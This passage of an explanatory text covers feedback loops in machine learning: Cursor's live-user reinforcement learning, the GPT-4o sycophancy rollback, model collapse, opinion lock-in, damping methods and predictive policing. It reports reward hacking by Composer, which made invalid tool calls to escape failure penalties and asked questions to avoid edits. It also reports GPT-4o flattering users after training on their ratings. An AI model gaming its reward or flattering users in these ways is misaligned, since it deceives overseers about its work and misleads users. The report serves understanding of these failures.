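1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions with the current version.
2. It converts users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts all the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
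4. It tests the new version, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version and starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release more than 30 versions in a week. It ran A/B tests of Composer 1.5, giving different versions to different users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor, which sells the product, published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error.

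Even if the figures are exact, they don't measure how Composer changes its users. Both groups in an A/B test arrive with habits they formed under earlier versions, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal a change that affects everyone. If programmers gradually stopped checking Composer's work, for example, more of its edits would survive and fewer people would complain in both groups. And if habits take months to change, no version is in use long enough for a test to measure its effect on them.

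### Two ways around a penalty

Composer learned to exploit two flaws in its reward. One involved the *tool calls* it issues to read files or run commands, which must be in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing.

Training can produce this behaviour gradually. Each penalised failure makes an honest attempt at a similar task less likely and everything else a little more likely, including broken calls, which are not penalised. This is also a case of selective observation, since Composer's own behaviour determined which of its failures reached the training data. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

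The other exploit was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Some questions are useful, but the reward never began to favour editing again, however many Composer asked. Jackson and colleagues noticed through monitoring that the share of responses with edits was declining, and they changed the reward. They report that the share would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

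Tab's reward includes the same incentive by design. A programmer loses nothing if Tab stays silent when it has no good suggestion, but someone who has asked Composer for an edit still needs the edit. The exploit could even have improved one of the published measures, because a larger share of Composer's edits would last if it made only safe ones.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model trained on real users has more trouble exploiting its reward undetected than one trained in a simulation, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it, whereas a simulated test only records a higher score. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on users' complaints affecting the reward. Complaints about broken tool calls did not, because Cursor discarded the whole example. Staff noticed the decline in editing because they were monitoring the editing rate.

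Cursor expects feedback to arrive more slowly as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users now typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit. If a task ran for ten hours, the model could have gone through two updates before the user judged the result, and the data would no longer be on-policy. Jackson and colleagues expect such feedback to be clearer, though, because the user would be judging finished work.

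Cursor trains its models only partly on live rewards. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further training an existing model, Kimi K2.5, on a large collection of code, then using reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Unwanted behaviour also appeared during this training. At times Composer 2 began writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, or used the command line as its only tool, and the researchers added rewards to discourage this.

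SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, tbreak reported. By December, it had renamed the product Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle has continued under the new owner.

Grok itself may have learned from live users on a slower cycle. According to Aigazine, in early 2026 the developer of Grok 4.20 deployed a version each week, collected feedback, trained on it and ran A/B tests before the next release. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a vendor's blog post, reports that Elon Musk confirmed the weekly upgrades in March. Both sources are weak, and neither makes clear whether users' reactions served directly as rewards or only helped engineers decide what to fix.

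### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can't rely on complaints to correct a model's faults when users like those faults. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

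The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

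A modest change in the weights of reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose an honest correction scores 1 point higher than a flattering answer on the main signal but 2 points lower in users' ratings. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher overall. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

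OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests also used thumbs ratings as one of their measures, so they shared a bias with the reward they were supposed to check.

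*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure, says it happened because the company gave too much weight to short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But, as with the recommenders trained on long-term engagement, it could also reward a chatbot for making its users easier to satisfy.

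In the GPT-4o case, users' ratings changed the model's behaviour, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days and gave no evidence that the flattery changed how people rated later answers. Cursor's training is a complete loop because each version collects the data used to train the next, and in the case of the broken tool calls, a model altered its own later training data. But neither company has shown that a model changed its users, who then altered its training. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only with simulated users.

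### Text that earlier models wrote

*Model collapse* is the gradual loss of information that occurs when each model in a series trains on text generated by the previous one. Rare expressions are the most likely to disappear, because a finite sample can easily miss them. Hardt cites a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues as a source of the concern about model collapse.

Suppose people choose a certain phrase on one of every 1,000 occasions when it would fit. A first model copies this rate exactly, and each later model learns from 1,000 such occasions in its predecessor's text. There is a 37% chance that the phrase never appears in the first sample, in which case no later model would ever use it. If the phrase survives, its frequency drifts at random from one model to the next until it disappears or replaces every alternative. Overall, the chance that it eventually disappears is 99.9%. Real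 models would fill some of these gaps by generalising from similar phrases, but they can't reliably recover information that is no longer in their data.

Fresh human text prevents this by bringing lost phrases back. If half of each training sample is human text, random errors in the phrase's frequency no longer accumulate without limit. In the long run, their standard deviation is about 15% larger than for a model trained on 1,000 human examples. With a tenth, it is about 2.3 times as large. Hardt also cites a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues on the stabilising effect of keeping real data while adding generated data.

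Hardt's own analysis leaves out sampling error and asks what happens to mistakes that the first model already has. Let P* be the probabilities with which people choose the next word in each context, Pₜ the current model's probabilities, and s the share of generated text in the next training set. A model that fits its data perfectly reproduces the mixture, so

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = s · (Pₜ − P*).

Each round multiplies the error by s, so s plays the same role as the contraction factor ρ. With 90% generated text, 22 rounds remove 90% of the initial error. With 100% generated text, the model never changes, because it reproduces its own probabilities exactly. Model collapse doesn't appear in this analysis because the analysis leaves out its causes, finite samples and imperfect fitting.

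The error still tends to zero if the human share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after n rounds is 1/(n + 1) of its initial size. If the share is instead 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size.

These results assume that developers throw away old generated text each round. In practice they often keep it, which preserves its mistakes and slows the correction. Suppose the initial pool of text is as large as one round's additions, and half of each addition is human text. Removing 90% of the initial error then takes about 130 rounds, compared with 4 if each model learns only from new text. If a tenth of each addition is human text, it takes about 15 billion rounds, compared with 22. Keeping old human text does help protect rare phrases.

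Hardt also assumes that each model copies its training data faithfully. If later training on human preferences makes a model use a phrase more often than it appears in the data, the phrase's frequency can settle above the human rate or keep rising, as happened with the two developers' models that trained on each other's output.

Researchers have trained models on data that earlier versions shaped in experiments, where they choose what each model learns from. The effect on commercial models is much harder to measure because developers don't know exactly how much of the text they collect from the web came from a model, and they change many other things between versions.

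### Text that people write under a model's influence

Hardt's result depends on a supply of human text that models haven't influenced. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) that this supply may be disappearing. Developers can filter out generated text or pay people to write new text, but neither helps if models have already influenced the writers.

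Suppose people use a certain word 10 times in every million, and the first model uses it 70 times. Each later model trains only on text written by people and matches their usage exactly. In each round, people's usage moves 20% of the way towards the current model's. If people return to their old rate of 10 before each round, successive models use the word 70, 22, 12.4 and 10.5 times, so the influence fades. But if people keep each new habit, both the models and the people settle at 22. The word then stays more than twice as common as it was at first, even though no generated text entered the training data.

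Studies cited by Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno suggest that language models affect human vocabulary. The studies found that words associated with the models had become more common in academic writing and in podcasts. The podcasts are better evidence of people's habits, because a model may have written part of an academic paper, whereas someone speaking without a script has to produce the words themselves. Some podcasts are scripted, however, and even a clear change in speech would show only that models influence people, not that later models had learned from the change.

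Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also cite controlled experiments in which AI assistance improved individuals' creative work but made different people's work more alike. They note that nobody has studied what happens when this more uniform work becomes training data for the same systems.

### A test on ChatGPT conversations

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for such a loop in people's beliefs. They begin with a mathematical model in which a group of people and an AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person makes their own measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count their evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and they count the same evidence again.

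In a group of n people, let u be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and v the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0.1 means treating a belief as a tenth as precise as its holder claims. If n · u · v is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the true value. If it is above 1, the group becomes certain of a false value, because confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that people might give less weight to each opinion as the group gets larger, in which case a large group wouldn't necessarily cross the threshold.

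The researchers then simulated the process in ordinary language. One copy of GPT-4.1-Nano acted as an authority, and 100 others played people with opinions on four questions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinions and published a summary, and the simulated people revised their views. On every question, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. In one case, the average rose from near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 to about 0.9.

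This shows that the mechanism can work, but the simulated people were language models instructed to trust the authority to a set degree, and they saw no new evidence about the question. No model was retrained, since the authority only read the latest opinions.

The study's real-world data come from WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. A language model extracted the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers grouped related concepts into a tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if the concepts in users' messages are all unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

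Qiu and colleagues reasoned that if people and models reinforce each other's ideas, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. They fitted separate curves to the data from before and after each switch and compared the curves' slopes at the switch date. Other influences on users usually change smoothly, so a sudden change in slope suggests that the new version caused it.

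On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three testable switches. Other measures mostly agreed for two of the switches but gave mixed results for the third, which was to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Over the whole year, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4's users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", but this test detects a change in the trend, which isn't necessarily a sudden drop.

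A second analysis followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, language, date and amount of use. All six diversity measures fell with each version change, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. These two measures fell by about 0.1 per change, roughly a seventh of the typical unexplained variation in a user's score. Neither decline would remain significant after a standard correction for making six comparisons. The decline in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

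Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why diversity changed. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to another, or something else that happened around the same dates may have caused the change. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. Because OpenAI may never have trained on these particular conversations, they also assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general.

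A more basic problem is that a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having seen newer human data. If it were better at a few popular tasks, people might use it mainly for those, and their messages would become less varied without any feedback through training. The results are therefore, at most, evidence that the model influences its users. They don't show that the new version behaved differently because earlier versions had influenced the people it learned from.

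Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could study how a chatbot affects its users by using a browser extension that randomly alters its answers. Researchers would need a developer's cooperation to test whether those effects carry over into models trained on users' messages. A developer could train one model on messages from people who had used its chatbot heavily and another on messages from similar people who had been randomly assigned to use it less, then compare the models.

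## Ways to damp the feedback

Developers who find that a model is shaping its own training data rarely want to stop updating it. They can instead *damp* the loop by changing the updating procedure so that each version influences the next less strongly. Some methods change the size or frequency of updates, and others change the training data. The right choice depends largely on whether the feedback makes the model overshoot or confirms its predictions.

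### Partial steps

The simplest method is to move the deployed model only part of the way towards the refitted one. In the running example, moving a fraction η of the way multiplies the distance to the stable prediction by 1 − η(1 − b), as with the receding target.

On a road where a is 90 cars a minute and b is −1.5, the stable forecast is 36. A service that starts at 40 and retrains fully will forecast 30, 45 and then 22.5, swinging more widely each time. If it moves only halfway to the retrained forecast each round (η = 0.5), it will forecast 35, 36.25 and then 35.94, because each round multiplies the error by −0.25. Any η between 0 and 0.8 would make the forecasts on this road converge to 36.

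Small steps therefore prevent overshooting, but with b = 1.5 they only delay divergence. The contraction factor ρ is 1.5 in both cases, so an operator who knows only ρ can't tell whether smaller steps will help.

Partial steps also slow the model's response to outside drift. If the stable prediction moves by Δ each round and b is 0.5, the model lags by 2Δ with full steps and by 10Δ with η = 0.2.

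Penalising each new model for its distance from the last one has much the same effect. If the loss is half the squared error and the penalty is λ/2 times the squared distance, the model moves a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the way to where ordinary retraining would put it. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, derived convergence rates for this kind of penalty and found no improvement on ordinary retraining.

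### Penalising large predictions

A penalty on the size of the predictions can stop a self-reinforcing runaway. Hardt adds δ times the squared prediction to the squared loss, which changes the update to

(a + bθ)/(1 + δ).

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the new fixed point by b/(1 + δ), so the predictions converge whenever |b| < 1 + δ. With a = 2, b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the predictions start at 0, 1, 1.75 and 2.31 and approach 4.

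But when the site predicts 4 minutes, viewers watch for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, so the penalised model has converged to a prediction that is half the actual watch time. At the fixed point, the outcome is always 1 + δ times the prediction, so a heavier penalty increases the relative error.

This may not matter to a site that only needs to rank videos. If b is the same for every video, each prediction settles at the same multiple of a, so the ranking matches how long viewers would watch each video without the model's influence. If b varies, the ranking can be wrong. With δ = 1, a second video with a = 3 and b = 0.5 settles at 2, below the first video's 4, although viewers would watch the second for longer without the model's influence.

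Hardt also analyses *normalisation*, which rescales all predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. If b is positive and the same for every video, the ranking again approaches the one that viewers' own interest would give, however strong the feedback is, although strong feedback slows this down. If the model's influence is nine times as strong as viewers' own interest, each round reduces the misalignment by at least a tenth, where misalignment is the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and that interest.

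Engineers can sometimes undo the distortion by calculating b from two successive updates, as in ordinary retraining. With the penalty, they must multiply the ratio of the updates by 1 + δ, which gives 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 in the example. The accurate stable prediction is −4 minutes, which is useless. The calculation helps more when b is below −1, because an accurate prediction then exists but ordinary retraining overshoots it by more with each update.

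Outside drift also distorts this estimate, most of all late in the process, when the updates are small. If the last update was 0.01 minutes and drift then raised a by 0.02, the engineers would conclude that b is 3.5. A change in b itself distorts the ratio in proportion to the current prediction, so the distortion is largest for highly rated videos. It is safer to measure b from the first updates because they are larger.

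Anagnostides and colleagues object that a penalty heavy enough to force convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria. If the video in the example lasts 10 minutes, ordinary retraining ends at an accurate prediction of 10. With a penalty of δ = 1, a deployed prediction of 10 becomes 5 at the next retraining and then falls towards 4, so the penalty removes the only accurate stable prediction. Whether that is a loss depends on the site's aims, since the prediction of 10 came true only because the site promoted the video so heavily.

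### Waiting longer between deployments

An operator can also keep improving a model privately and release it less often. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare *greedy deployment*, which releases the model after every record, with *lazy deployment*, which collects many records under one version before releasing the next.

With greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls at the 1/k rate given earlier, where k counts deployments. With lazy deployment, the operator can choose any positive α and achieve a rate of 1/k^α by collecting about k^(1.1α) records between deployments k and k + 1. Ignoring constants, cutting the squared distance to a hundredth takes 100 greedy deployments with one record each. With α = 2, lazy deployment needs only 10 deployments but nearly 600 records. This suits a large platform, where records are plentiful and each release is expensive.

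Strong feedback also favours waiting longer between deployments. Under greedy deployment, the noise in each record changes the model and therefore the data. In the bound given by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the number of greedy deployments grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)². Compared with no feedback, that is 4 times as many deployments at ρ = 0.5 and 100 times as many at ρ = 0.9. Lazy deployment behaves more like a full refit.

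Neither schedule has a guarantee when ρ is 1 or more. Waiting also leaves people with the old version for longer, and outside drift moves the target further in that time. Lee and Zrnic give bounds for both schedules under such drift.

### Averaging over past data

Each refit can use earlier logs as well as the latest one. In the running example, fitting the last two logs with equal weight sets the new prediction to a plus b times the average of the last two predictions. With b = −1.5, retraining now converges, and the error eventually shrinks by about 13% a round. With b = 0.5, averaging slows convergence, because the fraction of the error that remains after each round rises from 0.5 to about 0.64 in the long run. With b = 1.5, the predictions still diverge, but the error eventually grows by about 32% a round instead of 50%.

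Khorsandi and colleagues study this method using a contraction factor based on changes in predictions instead of parameters. They prove that the factor's worst-case limit is 1 for ordinary retraining, and argue that averaging the last two logs raises the limit to 2/√3 (about 1.155) when deployment hardly changes the mix of features. Averaging more logs has not given a better guarantee.

The running example suggests being careful about applying this to self-reinforcing loops. At b = 1.1, averaging only slows the growth from 10% to about 7% a round. A version with yes-or-no outcomes and a narrow range of predictions meets the theorem's stated conditions, but its updates also grow until the predictions reach the edge of the range, while the paper's bound implies that they shrink. The extended limit therefore seems safer to rely on for loops that overshoot than for self-reinforcing ones.

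Khorsandi and colleagues also show that, under the original contraction condition, no weighted average of past logs can guarantee a factor below ρ/2 per round. Their worst-case example is a chain of parameters in which each one affects its own data and the next one's. A change at the start takes one round to travel each link, and old logs contain no information about links the change hasn't reached.

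They tested longer averages in a simulation based on real credit records, in which applicants with a high predicted risk of default were more likely to have some of their features redrawn. Using two logs instead of one nearly halved the change in loss that each deployment caused in the early rounds. Each additional log helped less, while time and memory use grew in proportion to the number of logs. Old logs also reflect outside conditions that may no longer hold. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures average over the old models themselves, but they give similar people different predictions.

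### Leaving some cases untouched

The methods described so far either fail against self-reinforcing feedback or stop it by distorting the predictions. An alternative is to include some data that the model hasn't influenced. Lee and Zrnic showed that this weakens the feedback, and an operator can create such data deliberately. For instance, a video site could show a randomly ordered page to a random selection of visitors.

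With a = 2 and b = 1.5, if the site mixes the held-out visitors' records into the main log, retraining converges only if those visitors are more than a third of the audience. At 60%, the prediction settles at 5 minutes, but the held-out visitors watch for 2 minutes and the others for 9.5. If the engineers instead fit the model only to the held-out visitors' records, it immediately predicts 2 minutes, however small the group is, because those records contain no feedback.

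A small group gives noisier estimates. With 5% of visitors, random errors are about 4.5 times as large as with the full log. The prediction also measures interest without promotion, which is useful for ranking but differs from the 5 minutes that viewers will watch when they see the video in its new position.

A *holdout*, a group kept outside the system's influence, is often hard to isolate. For example, a driver who receives no forecast still meets the traffic that forecasts create, and a visitor who gets a random page of videos still sees ones that producers made to rank well. Context swapping between copies of an environment has the same difficulty.

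Withholding alerts can seriously harm patients. In the simulation closest to the Toronto hospital's experience, one alert in ten averted a bad outcome. At that rate, withholding 5% of 1,000 alerts would lead to about five avoidable bad outcomes. The better the evidence that the alerts work, the harder it is to justify withholding them. A hospital could randomise only borderline cases, where it is least sure that an alert helps, but it would then learn little about patients at high risk.

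If the system makes its choices at random with known probabilities, engineers can instead reweight the ordinary log. They divide each record's weight by the probability that the system would collect that record, so rarely chosen cases count more. Survey statisticians have used this method, called *Horvitz–Thompson estimation*, since 1952. It corrects for selective observation but not for the system's effect on outcomes. Cases with a very small probability get very large weights, which makes the estimates noisy, and cases with zero probability never appear.

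### Predictive policing

Police patrols show why reweighting can be necessary. Some police departments have used software that forecasts where crime will occur and sends officers there. The crimes those officers discover then enter the data for the next forecast. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of such software, on records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. Two areas with mostly poor, non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them, although estimates based on a health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city.

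The algorithm would have targeted black residents for policing at about twice the rate of white residents. This first test contained no feedback, because the forecasts didn't change the records. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data. The algorithm's forecasts of crime became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

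These were simulations, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use actual PredPol predictions. PredPol replied in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Leaving out data that depend heavily on police choices is one way to damp the feedback. According to The Markup, PredPol's founders later found that in Los Angeles the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. That comparison doesn't show that either method is free of feedback, since analysts often work from the same police records.

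*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour marks the district. Every day the officer draws a ball, patrols the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn.

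In an urn model of patrols, an officer chooses between districts A and B by drawing a coloured ball, and each recorded crime adds a ball of that district's colour. If both districts have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this, because every long-run split of patrols is equally likely when the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the share of patrols that go to B eventually approaches 100%, because each patrol in B adds slightly more balls on average than one in A, and those balls bring more patrols to B. An officer who chose each district with equal probability would record crimes in the correct ratio of 10 to 11.

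This result concerns the very long run. Ignoring chance, an officer who began with 100 records for each district would take about 8,000 years to reach a two-thirds share of patrols in B. The runaway is faster when crime rates differ more, officers record more crimes, or old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on the first district, which should have received 56.7% of them.

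Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback, because these crimes enter the data even when no officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the urn formula sends about 60% of patrols to the first Oakland district, which is much closer to the right share. But the formula assumes that people in both districts report crimes at the true rate, and Lum and Isaac point out that reporting depends on how much a community trusts the police.

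Ensign and colleagues correct the remaining bias by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the department keeps each crime discovered in A with probability 10% and each crime discovered in B with probability 90%. Records then grow in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate in A and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate in B. These factors are equal, so the relative growth of the records depends only on the crime rates. This is a version of Horvitz–Thompson estimation that drops records instead of weighting them.

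In simulations of PredPol, the ordinary version's forecasts varied wildly between runs. With the correction, they still fluctuated, but around the right ratio. The correction filters the software's input, so a police department could use it without access to the code.

However, with a 90–10 split and equal crime rates, this correction makes the department discard 82% of the crimes it discovers. It also adjusts only for how often officers visit a district, not for what they do there. If officers searched twice as many people per patrol in A, the corrected data would still overstate crime in A. Occasional random patrols would not solve this either, and they would send officers to places with no particular need for them. Lum and Isaac also note that heavy policing has been linked to worse mental and physical health among residents.

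### Modelling the response

Instead of weakening the feedback, an operator can estimate it and choose a model that allows for it. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, describe three steps:

1. Deploy a range of randomly chosen models and record the data that follow each one.
2. Assume a simple form for the response, such as a straight line, and fit its unknown constants.
3. Calculate which model would have the lowest loss if the fitted response were correct.

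This method aims at the optimal model instead of the stable one. Its excess loss is at most a constant times the error in the assumed response, plus a statistical term of order 1/√n for n records, ignoring logarithmic factors. More data shrink only the statistical term, and halving it takes about four times as many records. Lin and Zrnic cite a slower rate for a general exploration method that assumes no particular form of response. At that rate, halving the excess loss for a model with five parameters takes 64 times as many records.

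A model of how outcomes respond to predictions can be useful even when it is wrong. Lin and Zrnic give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the predicted probability of heads. The learner wrongly assumes a straight line, 0.5 + βθ. With μ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the fitted β approaches 0.25, and the method chooses θ = 0.75, which has an expected squared loss of 0.219. This is worse than the loss of 0.200 at the best choice, θ = 1, but better than the loss of 0.228 for the stable model that retraining would find.

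The method is riskiest when it relies on the fitted response outside the range the operator has tested. Suppose a video's viewing time is 2 + 0.9θ minutes, where θ is the predicted viewing time, for predictions up to 4, but stays at 5.6 above that because the video is already at the top of the page. Engineers who tested only predictions from 0 to 4 would fit the line perfectly and calculate a stable prediction of 20 minutes, but viewers would watch for only 5.6. Ordinary retraining from 0 would give predictions of 2, 3.8, 5.42 and then 5.6, the correct stable prediction.

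In synthetic experiments, Lin and Zrnic found that the plug-in method quickly reached a low loss when the assumed response was correct, and a somewhat higher one when it was wrong. Trial-and-error methods improved slowly, while retraining soon settled on a worse model. The Kenyan experiment offers some evidence from real people. When the rules were disclosed, the one that accounted for manipulation was more accurate than the standard one, even though the researchers' model overestimated manipulation.

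Exploration exposes people to deliberately varied models, some of them bad. Lin and Zrnic also warn that a simple model of the response may represent some demographic groups poorly. The average error could then be small even if the model makes poor decisions about those groups.

The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Loop it suits | Main cost | Evidence beyond theory |
|---|---|---|---|
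| Partial steps | Overshooting | Slower response to outside drift | Simulations of competing predictors |
| Penalty on large predictions | Either kind, if only the ranking matters | Predictions that are too small | Grid simulations of a related penalty |
| Lazy deployment | Strong feedback with ρ below 1 | More records, and old versions stay in use longer | Simulations |
| Averaging past data | Overshooting | Memory, computing time and outdated records | Credit and ride-sharing simulations |
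| Held-out cases | Either kind, if the group is isolated | Worse service or withheld care, and noisier estimates | Pinterest used random samples to fill gaps in its logs |
| Reweighting | Selective observation with known probabilities | Noise or discarded records | Simulations with Oakland data; Pinterest corrected clicks for position |
| Plug-in methods | Either kind, if the response has a known form | Exploration, and errors from a wrong response model | Simulations and the Kenyan field experiment |
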